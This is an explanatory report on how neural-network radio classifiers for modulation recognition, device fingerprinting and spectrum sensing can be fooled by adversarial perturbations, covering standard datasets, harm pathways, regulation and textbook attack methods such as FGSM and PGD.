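# Adversarial vulnerability as a safety issue in AI-based radio identification systems

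## How radio systems learn to recognise signals and transmitters

AI-based radio identification uses trained neural networks to work out, from a received radio wave alone, what kind of signal it is, which device sent it, or whether anyone is using a band. Engineers spent decades on these problems with statistics and hand-built rules, but since about 2016 researchers have mostly turned to networks that learn from recorded or simulated examples. Like image classifiers, these networks can give a wrong answer when someone adds a small, specially computed change (a perturbation) to the signal, even though ordinary noise of the same strength would rarely cause that error. Engineers call the altered input an adversarial sample. How much this weakness matters depends on what the networks do, how well they do it and who relies on them.

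### From antenna to label

A transmitter sends data by varying a steady wave according to an agreed scheme, called the modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), one of the simplest, uses two phases half a cycle apart, one for zero and the other for one. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases to carry two bits at a time, and 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude to carry four.

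At the receiving end, an antenna picks up the wave along with everything else on the air. The receiver selects a slice of spectrum, shifts it down to a low frequency and measures it, often millions of times a second. Each measurement, or sample, is a pair of numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), that can be plotted as a point. The point's distance from the origin, √(I² + Q²), is the wave's amplitude and its direction is the phase, so a sample with I = 3 and Q = 4 has an amplitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. The symbols of a clean QPSK signal form four clusters, 90 degrees apart around the origin. Noise blurs the clusters, and a slightly mistuned receiver makes the whole plot rotate.

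I/Q samples keep nearly all the detail in the band, but they produce a lot of data. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, calculates in *Next generation spectrum monitoring* (2024) that a 20 MHz slice produces 800 megabits a second, or about 360 gigabytes an hour, with a quarter extra for the filter and two 16-bit numbers per sample. A spectrogram, which records only how much power is at each frequency over time, takes just 86 megabytes an hour for the same slice at one scan a second. Power alone is enough to tell whether a channel is busy, but recognising the type of signal often requires I/Q samples without gaps. One solution is to run the neural network at the sensor and transmit only its labels, though an operator who later doubts a label may then have no recording to check it against.

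O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017) describe a typical network in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. Its input is 1,024 I/Q samples, a grid of 2 × 1,024 numbers. The first layer slides 64 short filters along the samples and records how strongly each stretch matches each filter. A pooling step then keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length. Seven such rounds reduce the 1,024 positions to 8, and three further layers turn these into 24 scores, one for each modulation the network is trained to recognise. The scores are positive and always add up to one, and the highest gives the label. The network therefore assigns one of the 24 labels even to a signal of some other type.

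The network has roughly 257,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at arbitrary values. For each labelled training example, the software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the network can distinguish BPSK from QPSK, although nobody has written a rule for either.

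Recognition accuracy depends heavily on noise. Received powers span a very wide range, so engineers compare them in decibels (dB), defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of one power divided by another. If a signal arrives with 50 units of power and the noise has 0.5, the ratio is 100 and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 20 dB. If the signal fades to 5 units, the SNR drops to 10 dB. At 0.5 units it is 0 dB, and at 0.005 units it is −20 dB, with the noise a hundred times stronger than the signal. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a change added at −30 dB relative to the signal has a thousandth of its power but about 3 per cent of its amplitude. In tests by O'Shea and colleagues, every modulation type passed 80 per cent accuracy by around 10 dB, while the easiest and hardest types were some 18 dB apart.

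### The three identification tasks

**Modulation classification** takes I/Q samples, or features computed from them, and returns the name of a modulation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, treat it as a choice among hypotheses. They model the received signal as a function of one candidate modulation and nuisance quantities (fading, timing error, frequency offset and phase), plus noise. The classifier has to identify the modulation without knowing the nuisance quantities. A receiver can use the result to choose the right demodulator. A regulator can use it to check that a licensee is transmitting what the licence allows, or to trace interference, including interference on civil aviation's ground-to-air links, which Huang and colleagues single out.

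**Radio fingerprinting** identifies the individual device that sent a signal. Even transmitters from the same production line differ slightly in their oscillators, mixers and amplifiers, and these differences leave small distortions in the signal that do not disturb the data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues built a fingerprinting system, described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), in which a receiver collects packets from known devices, aligns and normalises them, corrects the frequency offset and extracts the preamble, the standard opening of a packet. A neural network then outputs a device number. A network operator could compare that number with the identity the device claims, which is attractive for cheap sensors with little computing power to spare for cryptography. Researchers have proposed the same check for satellites.

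**Spectrum sensing** determines whether a channel is in use, and sometimes by whom. The classical method compares the power in each channel with a threshold. Neural networks take I/Q samples or a spectrogram and label each channel, or each region of the spectrogram, as empty or as a particular service. techUK's *Artificial Intelligence for Spectrum Management* (2025), a study for the British industry's Spectrum Policy Forum, describes examples from the software firm MathWorks in which a network trained on synthetic data labels radar, 5G and LTE signals this way. The label can trigger a transmission, because spectrum-sharing systems let others use what ITU calls spectrum holes, times or places at which the band's primary user is silent. A missed detection can let a second user transmit over the primary user's signal, which is why the detection of naval radar in the shared 3.5 GHz band gets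 so much attention.

### Why learned features replaced designed ones

Before deep learning, engineers recognised modulations using statistics whose values differ from one modulation to another. One of the simplest is the average of the squared samples, with each I/Q pair written as a complex number x = I + jQ. BPSK symbols are +1 and −1, so their squares are all 1 and the average is 1. QPSK symbols are 1, j, −1 and −j, so their squares are 1, −1, 1 and −1 and the average is 0. The fourth powers of the QPSK symbols are all 1, so their average is 1 rather than 0. Higher moments help to separate denser schemes.

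Averages computed from a signal's samples can reveal its modulation, but they are fragile. A small frequency offset steadily rotates the samples, and over a long enough window the telltale average shrinks towards zero. Such statistics also discard much of the data. O'Shea and colleagues used a strong classifier fed with 28 of them as a baseline, which reduced each example from 2,048 numbers to 28 before any learning began. On 11 fairly easy modulations at high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the baseline scored 94.6 per cent and their best neural network 99.8 per cent. The gap was wider on a harder set of 24. Across a range of simulated channel faults, the network's accuracy at high SNR ran from about 80 per cent down to 59, and the baseline's from about 61 down to 45. With a moderate oscillator offset, the network matched the baseline's accuracy at an SNR nearly 6 dB lower.

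Convenience was another reason to use neural networks. A statistic derived for phase-shift keying is of little use for analogue speech, but the same network can learn to recognise both from examples, and an operator can retrain it when a new protocol appears. Fingerprinting also benefited from learning features from data. Ma and colleagues argue that hand-picked features, such as frequency offset alone, can miss how the imperfections of several components combine.

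Classifiers that learn their own features need a lot of training data. In the 2017 experiments, accuracy stayed near chance until the training set held 4,000 to 8,000 examples, and it kept improving up to about a million. Huang and colleagues still consider classifiers built on designed features the better fit for small embedded devices, because these classifiers need little memory and energy.

### The standard datasets

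Few laboratories can collect and label a million radio signals, so most published work on modulation classification relies on two public datasets. O'Shea and his collaborators created both, and the company DeepSig distributes them. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes their contents as follows.

| | RML2016.10A | RML2018.01A |
|---|---|---|
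| Modulation classes | 11 | 24 |
| Signals | 220,000 | more than 2.5 million |
| Length of each signal | 128 I/Q samples | 1,024 I/Q samples |
| SNR range | −20 to +18 dB | −20 to +30 dB |

RML2016.10A is entirely synthetic. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) used the complete works of Shakespeare as the data for the digital modulations and an episode of the podcast *Serial* for the analogue ones. The modulated signals were passed through a software model of a radio channel that simulated clock drift, fading and noise, and short pieces were cut from the output at random.

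The choice of source still affects the scores. Huang and colleagues compared eight networks on this file and found that almost all of them misclassified wideband FM as amplitude modulation, which the researchers attributed to pauses in the speech. The best accuracy at any noise level was 91.59 per cent, and some of the remaining errors were probably due to the podcast rather than the networks.

Sources disagree on how RML2018.01A was made. *ALWNN Empowered Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) describes it as synthesised in software, while *HFEMCNet* (2026) describes a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings. DeepSig's description matches the second. Most of the data is probably still simulated, because the recordings in the 2017 experiments all had an SNR of roughly 10 dB, whereas the dataset's SNRs span 50 dB.

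Those recordings were also made in easy conditions, with the two radios almost side by side in a laboratory. Even so, networks trained only on simulated signals scored 64 to 80 per cent on them without further training, compared with 84 to 96 per cent on synthetic data. A network trained directly on the recordings reached 95.6 per cent. A high score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence about performance in a street or at an airfield. DeepSig now offers its datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to build new ones from real data, but papers published in July and September 2026 were still using both.

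### What is in service, on trial and on paper

Papers in this field usually open with a list of uses. *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists spectrum awareness, adaptive transmission and user authentication. These lists describe possible uses and are poor evidence that anyone has installed the technique.

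There is better evidence that signal recognition is sold as a product. ITU wrote in 2024 that some commercial monitoring software already classified LTE, Wi-Fi and 5G signals with high accuracy by running a neural network on I/Q samples. A revised edition, *Next generation spectrum monitoring* (2026), has since replaced that text. DeepSig sells a signal-detection package of this kind, and RF Globalnet's *DeepSig Unveils A New Way To See Signals* announces version 4.0. Neither source identifies customers or explains what they do with the labels.

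Drone detection comes closest to documented operational use. Sensors listen for the radio link between a drone and its controller and compare it with a library of known signals. In Military + Aerospace Electronics' *Why drone detection is becoming a spectrum intelligence problem*, Bill Ostrowski of the manufacturer MyDefence describes an on-device neural layer that covers signals missing from the library. A competitor, DroneShield, planned to put its RfAI-3 classifier on new hardware from 2026, according to the same publication's *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize*. These accounts come largely from vendors describing their own products. In this industry, "RF fingerprint" generally means the signal pattern of a drone model or protocol, and the sensor cannot always identify a specific aircraft. Operators can check the sensor's identification against radar and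 cameras before they act.

Fingerprinting in the strict sense, meaning authenticating a single transmitter, is at an earlier stage. Ma and colleagues call it an emerging technique, and they tested it with one software-defined receiver and ten off-the-shelf transmitters. Modulation classification has a much larger literature, but Huang and colleagues grade its validation as "mostly simulation, some OTA" (over the air). They add that a model's parameter count, the usual measure of its computational demands, is not enough to tell whether it will run fast enough on real hardware.

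Spectrum management falls in between, with many trials but little routine use. South Korea piloted a system at three monitoring sites, using sensors that covered 30 MHz to 7.5 GHz and software trained to spot unusual events in spectrogram images. Its government planned to extend the system nationwide. In Britain, techUK judged in February 2025 that AI in spectrum management was "still in its early days". One of the systems it reviewed was DeepSense, a research network that finds gaps across a wide band in real time but has trouble when the SNR is low. Fifteen months later, techUK's *UK SPF Cluster 1 event roundup* (2026) still described real-time spectrum allocation by AI as a future development, with shared testbeds to prepare for it. The liveliest discussion at that workshop was about how to prove that spectrum decisions made by software within milliseconds remain safe, fair and compliant.

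## How a wrong label becomes a safety problem

A wrong label can hurt someone only if a person or program acts on it, the action changes something outside the computer, and nobody reverses the change in time. Radio identification systems differ widely at each of these steps, so the same mistake can be a nuisance in one system and dangerous in another.

### From label to harm

Consider a sensor that listens for a radar in a shared band. Its neural network labels each stretch of I/Q samples "radar" or "no radar", and a decision rule turns the labels into a command. For example, three "no radar" labels in a row might open the channel to other users. A controller carries out the command, and phones and base stations begin to transmit. If the labels are wrong and the transmitters are close enough to the radar, their signals raise the noise at its antenna, and it may miss a weak echo from a boat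 or an aircraft. Whether anyone comes to harm then depends on whether a second radar, a lookout or a transponder reveals the same object.

The probability of harm is roughly a product of four factors:

P(harm) = P(wrong label) × P(action, given the wrong label) × P(dangerous change, given the action) × P(no recovery, given the change)

Experiments with adversarial samples usually measure only the first factor. Suppose an attack makes 90 per cent of the labels wrong, but staff compare each label with a second sensor and act on only one wrong label in a hundred. The product of the first two factors is 0.009, and the other two reduce it further. Without the comparison, staff would act on every wrong label, and the product of the first two would be 0.9. A designer can therefore make a system much safer without making its neural network harder to fool.

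An attacker can also raise the later factors, for instance by waiting until the second sensor is under repair. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) measure risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They note that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

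Some of the possible harm is social rather than physical. A regulator might penalise the wrong licensee, or a false "radar" label might close a band and leave a district without mobile service.

### One error in three systems

Suppose a neural network receives a signal from an unexpected source and labels it as coming from a familiar, permitted one.

A regulator's monitoring system might label an unlicensed transmitter as a local broadcaster. The immediate result is a wrong log entry, but nobody sends an inspector, so the unlicensed station stays on the air longer. If that station interferes with aircraft radio, the error prolongs the danger, though pilots would probably report the interference anyway. An analyst can still correct the entry later if the monitoring station kept the I/Q samples.

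If a system that clears a band for radar mistakes the radar for an ordinary mobile signal, the software leaves mobile users on the air, and they interfere with the radar for as long as the labels stay wrong. No one checks the label before the software acts, and a correction the next morning does not help a ship that needed its radar overnight. If the system instead labels a mobile signal as radar, the software shuts down transmitters that people may need for emergency calls. However, the sensor keeps producing new labels, so an attacker has to keep fooling it to sustain either error.

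A system that admits devices to a network by radio fingerprinting might mistake a stranger's transmitter for a registered temperature sensor. A single wrong label may be enough to cause harm, because an admitted device often stays connected for the whole session. The harm depends on what the impostor can do on the network. In an office it might read traffic, while in a chemical plant it might report a false temperature to the software that controls a cooling valve. Checking a cryptographic key alongside the fingerprint would still keep the stranger out, but an operator who uses fingerprinting in place of keys loses that protection.

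### Safety, security and reliability

Engineers use three terms to describe how such systems can be trustworthy. **Safety** is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. **Security** is resistance to deliberate action. **Reliability** is a low rate of random failure.

A system can be reliable, secure or safe without having the other two properties. The classifier that scored 99.8 per cent on 11 modulations in the 2017 experiments was highly reliable under those conditions, but the score does not measure its behaviour under attack. A monitoring log can be insecure and still fairly safe if people verify entries before acting on them. A sensor with frequent false alarms is unreliable, yet it may still protect a radar from interference while needlessly keeping mobile users off the band.

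The distinction between reliability and security matters most when engineers add redundancy, which can greatly reduce failures from random errors but do little to stop an attacker. Suppose the radar sensor wrongly reports "no radar" 1 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and the sensor produces ten labels a second. If the channel opens after three "no radar" labels in a row, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about one false opening every 28 hours while the radar is transmitting. Requiring five in a row lengthens the interval to about 32 years. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when the signal fades, so the actual intervals would be shorter. But if an attacker can make 90 per cent of the labels wrong, the chance of five wrong labels in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

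*Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides security into confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability, and treats reliability as a separate requirement. Losing integrity, authenticity or availability is not automatically a safety failure. A fooled fingerprinting system loses authenticity because it accepts a false identity. A fooled spectrum sensor loses integrity because its output no longer matches what is on the air, and the users it shuts out lose availability.

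### What the radio papers mean by danger

Most papers on adversarial attacks against radio classifiers make a security claim. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) approach the problem "from the perspective of intelligent-system security" and name broken communication links and spoofing, in which one transmitter passes for another, as harms. Both are plausible, but they depend on what happens after a signal is mislabeled. The experiments don't cover this, because they measure how often a classifier labels stored signals correctly and include no working link or receiver. Tian and colleagues likewise describe the security of AI models as the "premise" of "efficient and credible applications", which concerns whether engineers can trust the technology rather than whether people could be injured.

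In a Chinese-language review, *Research Progress of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Signal Modulation Recognition*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2023) write that nobody can guarantee the reliability and robustness of deep learning in real deployments, and they give malicious interference from adversarial samples as a main reason. They describe this as a reliability problem, but under the definitions above, a failure that someone causes on purpose is a security failure. The distinction matters because an engineer who reads "unreliable" may respond with more training data or repeated measurements, and neither is an adequate defense against an attacker. They add that recognition errors would seriously harm cognitive radio, electronic reconnaissance and satellite navigation, but in that passage they do not explain how a wrong label would cause the harm.

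There is little evidence that translation hides safety claims in this literature. It could in principle, because much of the literature comes from Chinese institutions and the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. But Jiang and colleagues list *wuxian anquan* among their keywords, and the English version of the list has "wireless security". Tian and colleagues, writing in English from Harbin, also chose "security", as did Liu, Wang and colleagues in Zhengzhou. In all three papers the surrounding text is about attackers and defences, so "security" is the natural reading. Chinese engineers also have compound terms for when the difference matters, such as *gongneng anquan* for functional safety and *xinxi anquan* for information security.

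The ambiguity of *anquan* is more likely to mislead in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues propose studying adversarial attacks from the standpoint of the *anquan* of artificial intelligence. A translator could render that as "AI safety", which would suggest a concern with accidents or loss of control, but the rest of the sentence is about designing more robust algorithms. The loose use of *reliability* cannot come from *anquan*, because Chinese has a separate word for reliability, *kekaoxing*, which the review uses.

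English-language sources also conflate the terms. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning threaten "security, privacy, and safety". *Future G Network's New Reality* (2025) goes further, warning of "phantom dangers" and "invisible threats" that could lead to "direct and catastrophic physical harm". It concerns mobile networks that also act as sensors, detecting people and objects by the radio waves they reflect. An autonomous vehicle that brakes for a phantom, or fails to brake for a real pedestrian, is a safety problem. But an error in locating a pedestrian can lead to physical harm much more directly than an error in distinguishing BPSK from QPSK, so the warning does not apply to radio identification without an argument for each step between the wrong label and the harm.

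Sanon, Sant and Schotten (2025) argue in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* that not every adversarial technique poses a substantial risk to mobile networks, and they rank the techniques by feasibility and impact. Feasibility depends largely on how much of a perturbation survives a real radio channel, and impact depends on what the network does with the label.

### When the perturbation protects the sender

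Some researchers aim to protect the transmitter from the classifier's owner, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the owner needs protection. Modulation classification is useful to eavesdroppers because they usually need to know how a signal carries its data before they can recover the data. In the military case that Jiang and colleagues describe, the eavesdropper intercepts an opponent's signal, recognises its modulation and parameters, then demodulates and decrypts it. A transmitter may be able to disrupt the recognition step by adding a perturbation to its own signal.

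*Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in simulation. The eavesdropper filtered out frequencies outside the wanted band, then passed the signal through a neural network trained on 26 modulations. The transmitter added a perturbation at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB, a hundredth of the signal's power. The test signals had an SNR of 18 dB, so the perturbation was slightly weaker than the noise.

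Four established methods changed the label of 92 to 98 per cent of the signals that the network had classified correctly without the filter, and 41 to 45 per cent with a 135 kHz filter. These methods spread their power across the whole sampled band, so the filter removed the part outside the signal's own frequencies. Wen and colleagues confined the perturbation to those frequencies and to the stretches of the signal to which the network was most sensitive. Their version changed 93 per cent of the labels without the filter and 90 per cent with it, and the rate stayed above 87 per cent with four types of filter at three bandwidths.

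Real eavesdroppers would be harder to fool. The transmitter in the experiment computes its perturbation from the eavesdropper's own classifier, which a real eavesdropper would want to keep secret. Wen and colleagues leave unknown classifiers and the effects of fading to future work. They also stress that the perturbation must not spoil reception for the intended receiver, but they do not report a bit error rate. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work that considered both the intended receiver and the eavesdropper, including an experiment by Flowers and colleagues that prioritized the intended receiver's bit error rate over the eavesdropper's mistakes.

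A successful perturbation conceals only the modulation, and only from one kind of classifier. An eavesdropper who suspects a trick can try another classifier, measure the signal by hand or test each common demodulator in turn. Encryption protects the content even if the eavesdropper knows the modulation. A perturbation offers only a success rate against the classifiers that someone has tested, whereas other physical-layer methods, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues survey, come with mathematical guarantees. In Aaron Wyner's wiretap model, a sender can transmit at a positive rate while the eavesdropper learns essentially nothing, provided that the intended receiver has the better channel. In covert communication, which aims to hide that anyone is transmitting, the number of bits a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the number of channel uses, so a hundred times as many uses carry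 ten times as many hidden bits.

The privacy case shows that who counts as the attacker depends on the conflict, not the technique. In the NIST taxonomy, Wen and colleagues' transmitter is the adversary, and it violates the integrity of the eavesdropper's model. From the sender's point of view, the eavesdropper is the adversary and the perturbation protects confidentiality. A journalist under hostile surveillance and a pirate station avoiding the regulator could use the same method. Wen and colleagues list detecting illegal transmitters among the legitimate uses of modulation classification, and any perturbation that reliably defeated eavesdroppers would probably hinder that work too. Whether the perturbation creates a safety problem depends on which system can no longer identify the signal and who relies on that system.

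### What official texts cover

Governments expect future mobile networks to rely much more on AI and radio sensing. In security principles issued on behalf of several governments, the Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT, 2026) predicts that 6G will support both as built-in functions. Most official guidance on the resulting risks covers AI in general, and little of it deals with radio identification.

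In the United States, the most relevant body is the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), which advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). When it set the council's tasks, the FCC warned that AI could become "yet another threat vector to network security" (*CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups*, 2024). The council's 2025 report on AI, quoted in Friedman's *FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI* (2025), calls for protecting training data, models and their parameters. These protections make a model harder to steal or alter, but an adversarial sample arrives through the antenna and does not change the training data, the model or its parameters.

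The FCC (2026) scheduled a vote on three reports, including one on 6G security and reliability, for the council's final meeting on 24 March 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the 6G report lists manipulation of algorithms and system-level failures among the risks of AI. It also warns that outages will matter more as healthcare, transport and public safety come to depend on the network. An outage, whether accidental or deliberate, could therefore lead to physical harm.

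Ericsson had a leading role in the study, and its *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security* adds the corruption of sensing data to the list of risks. It also reports a recommendation that industry formalise standards for the secure use of AI in critical communications infrastructure. *The Architectural Imperative of 6G*, by the security firm Palindrome Technologies, includes model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to get past security classifiers, among the report's high-probability risks. The other two accounts do not mention evasion, and Palindrome has a commercial interest in the subject, so its emphasis deserves some caution. None of the three accounts mentions modulation classification or radio fingerprinting. The working group's early outline, archived by Policy Commons, did list spectrum-sharing attacks and jamming under physical-layer security, which are closer to the subject. The council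 only makes recommendations, which do not bind the regulator or the industry.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. It classes evasion as an integrity violation and excludes ordinary inaccuracy, so it covers a radio classifier's security but not its reliability. Its introduction illustrates evasion with examples from computer vision, in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and a model misread stop signs as speed limit signs. The definitions apply to radio signals with little change, but the examples transfer less well because a misread stop sign leads directly to a dangerous manoeuvre, while most radio labels pass through several further decisions.

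In 2025, the Securing AI committee of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published TS 104 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI systems of every kind. A different ETSI group wrote *Integrated Sensing And Communications (ISAC); Security, Privacy, Trustworthiness and Sustainability* (2026), which covers radio networks that sense their surroundings rather than software that identifies transmitters. That report represents the views of the participating members and sets no requirements. *Security and Privacy in 6G Mobile*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, comes closer to radio identification. It lists evasion attacks, along with jamming and spoofing, as possible threats to the availability of spectrum.

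The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force, and it mentions adversarial samples. Article 15 of the original 2024 text requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article covers random faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, much as engineers separate reliability from security.

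The Act does not name radio identification, so a classifier has to qualify as high-risk by another route. Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the amending regulation, calls the notion of a safety component "crucial" to the classification of some high-risk systems (recital 7). Under the Act's original recitals, a safety component of critical infrastructure directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, and a component intended solely for cybersecurity does not count. A fingerprinting system that only authenticates devices would therefore probably fall outside this category, even in a network where an impostor could cause physical harm. A sensor that protects a safety-critical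 radar more plausibly has a safety function, but the radar is not obviously part of critical digital infrastructure.

Annex I offers a second route, through existing product law. The original text lists the radio equipment directive there, but an AI system qualifies only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, including many military signal classifiers. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which include most of the prototypes in the academic literature.

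None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. The amending regulation postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028.

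## How an adversarial sample differs from an ordinary error

Noise, fading, drifting hardware and unfamiliar signals all lower a radio classifier's accuracy, sometimes by as much as a deliberate attack would. To make an adversarial sample, an attacker uses the classifier itself or a substitute model to compute a change to the signal. This gives the attacker some control over when the error occurs and which wrong label the classifier assigns.

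### Errors that need no attacker

Noise removes information. When it blurs the sixteen clusters of 16QAM into a single cloud, the constellation plot looks much like that of a denser scheme, and no classifier could separate the two reliably. Fading depends on the surroundings, because reflections arrive slightly late and add to the direct wave. Signals in one building can therefore differ from those a network was trained on in another. The receiver also adds its own distortions to the transmitter's. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small change in those distortions reduced classification accuracy by about 20 per cent. This matters in practice because operators replace receivers when they fail.

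Even with the same transmitter and receiver, signals can come to differ from the training data as the devices warm up. In one test in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026), a fingerprinting method that ignored temperature fell to about 40 per cent accuracy as conditions departed from those in training, while one that accounted for temperature stayed above 97 per cent.

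Signal types absent from training cause a different kind of error, because most classifiers have no label for "none of these". According to *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), such a classifier assigns an unregistered transmitter to the registered device with the closest features, and so admits it without any perturbation. Designers can add an extra output for unknown devices. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) argues that real radio environments need something similar, since they contain too many possible modulations and intruders to list in advance. A model can also do worse when the right label is available but the training examples are missing. *Seeing Radio* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model that classifies pictures of signals fell from 89.55 to 78.90 per cent when 16 modulations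 were withheld from its training.

An engineer can usually trace such errors to a physical cause and reduce them by adding training data from the missing conditions. Errors on familiar kinds of input also tend to occur on hard cases. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) showed this with a network that had to decide whether a curve in an artificial image crossed itself. Because software generated every image, they could estimate how far each one lay from the point at which the right answer would change. About 53 per cent of the misclassified images lay within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 6 per cent of all images.

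Unlike ordinary errors, adversarial errors were about as likely on obvious crossings as on doubtful ones. A barely visible change to the pixels cut the network's accuracy from 98.75 to 12.86 per cent. When Kindermans and Staats searched only among images that their generating process could have produced, accuracy under the most effective attack was still 94.8 per cent. If this result carries over to radio, most adversarial samples are signals that no ordinary combination of transmitter, channel and receiver would produce, so collecting more ordinary recordings would not supply them.

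### Computing a perturbation

An adversarial sample can be written as x' = x + r, where x is a list of numbers that the classifier labels correctly and r is a perturbation that changes the classifier's label without changing the right answer. For example, a QPSK signal with a weak r added is still a QPSK signal. Radio researchers generally limit the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), but image researchers often limit the largest change to any single number and call that limit ε.

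The attacker finds r with the same calculus that trained the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works out how the loss would change if each input number rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

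x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. If the slopes for three inputs are 0.2, −1.5 and 0.01, and ε is 0.03, the inputs change by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. The loss rises by about 0.03 × (0.2 + 1.5 + 0.01), or 0.05, and no other change within the limit would raise it more as long as the slopes stay constant. To make a particular wrong label more likely, an attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

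The gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and reducing the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. PGD needs more computation than FGSM but generally succeeds with less perturbation power.

Both methods compute a new perturbation for every signal, which is a problem in radio because a packet may be over before the calculation finishes. An attacker can avoid this by preparing a universal perturbation in advance from a collection of example signals. For each example that the classifier still labels correctly, the software adds the smallest change that would alter the label, then trims the total back to the power limit. It repeats this until the single perturbation causes errors on enough of the collection. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which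 introduced the idea for images, attributes its success to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another. Because of these correlations, a change that moves one input across the boundary will often move others across too. A universal perturbation needs more power than one computed for a single signal because it fits each signal less well.

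### Why random noise of equal power does so little

The simplest classifier multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and chooses one of two labels depending on whether the total, or score, is above a threshold. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and a perturbation changes each input by an amount a. If an attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, every product rises by a and the score rises by n × a.

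Random noise of equal power also changes each input by about a, but its signs are independent of the weights, so most of the changes cancel. The score typically shifts by only √n × a (one standard deviation), so the aligned perturbation moves it √n times as far.

A signal in RML2016.10A has 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers, so noise would typically need 16 times the adversarial perturbation's amplitude, or 256 times its power (24 dB), to shift the score as far. A signal in RML2018.01A has 2,048 numbers, so noise would need about 45 times the amplitude, or 2,048 times the power (33 dB).

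Suppose a signal consists of 256 input numbers with a typical size of 1, and the PSR is −30 dB. Each number then changes by about 0.032. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 8.1, while noise typically shifts it by 0.5. If the signal's score is 4 above the threshold, the perturbation would change the label even at half its amplitude. Noise would change the label only if its shift were about eight standard deviations from its average, which happens less than once in a hundred trillion signals.

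For a fixed power, the attacker does best by making each change proportional to its weight, and the advantage over noise is still √n even when the weights are unequal. The sign method gains less when the weights vary, because it puts as much power into inputs with small weights as into those with large ones.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of the √n rule for linear classifiers and extended it to classifiers with gently curving decision boundaries. They also considered an attacker who can change the input only in m randomly chosen directions. The smallest successful perturbation then grows by a factor of roughly √(n/m). With 16 directions out of 256, the attacker needs about four times the amplitude, or 12 dB more power, but still much less than random noise would need.

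Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial samples and errors caused by random noise lie in the same region of misclassified inputs, and that an attacker simply finds the nearest point in it. For a linear classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of noisy inputs, the nearest error lies 2.33σ from the clean input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the input's n numbers. A typical noisy input lies √n × σ away. With 256 numbers that is 16σ, so the nearest error is about seven times closer, and an attacker can reach it with about 17 dB less power than the noise. Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors of several image networks at roughly the distances this calculation predicts. An engineer can therefore treat a small error rate in strong noise as a warning of adversarial samples at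 much lower power.

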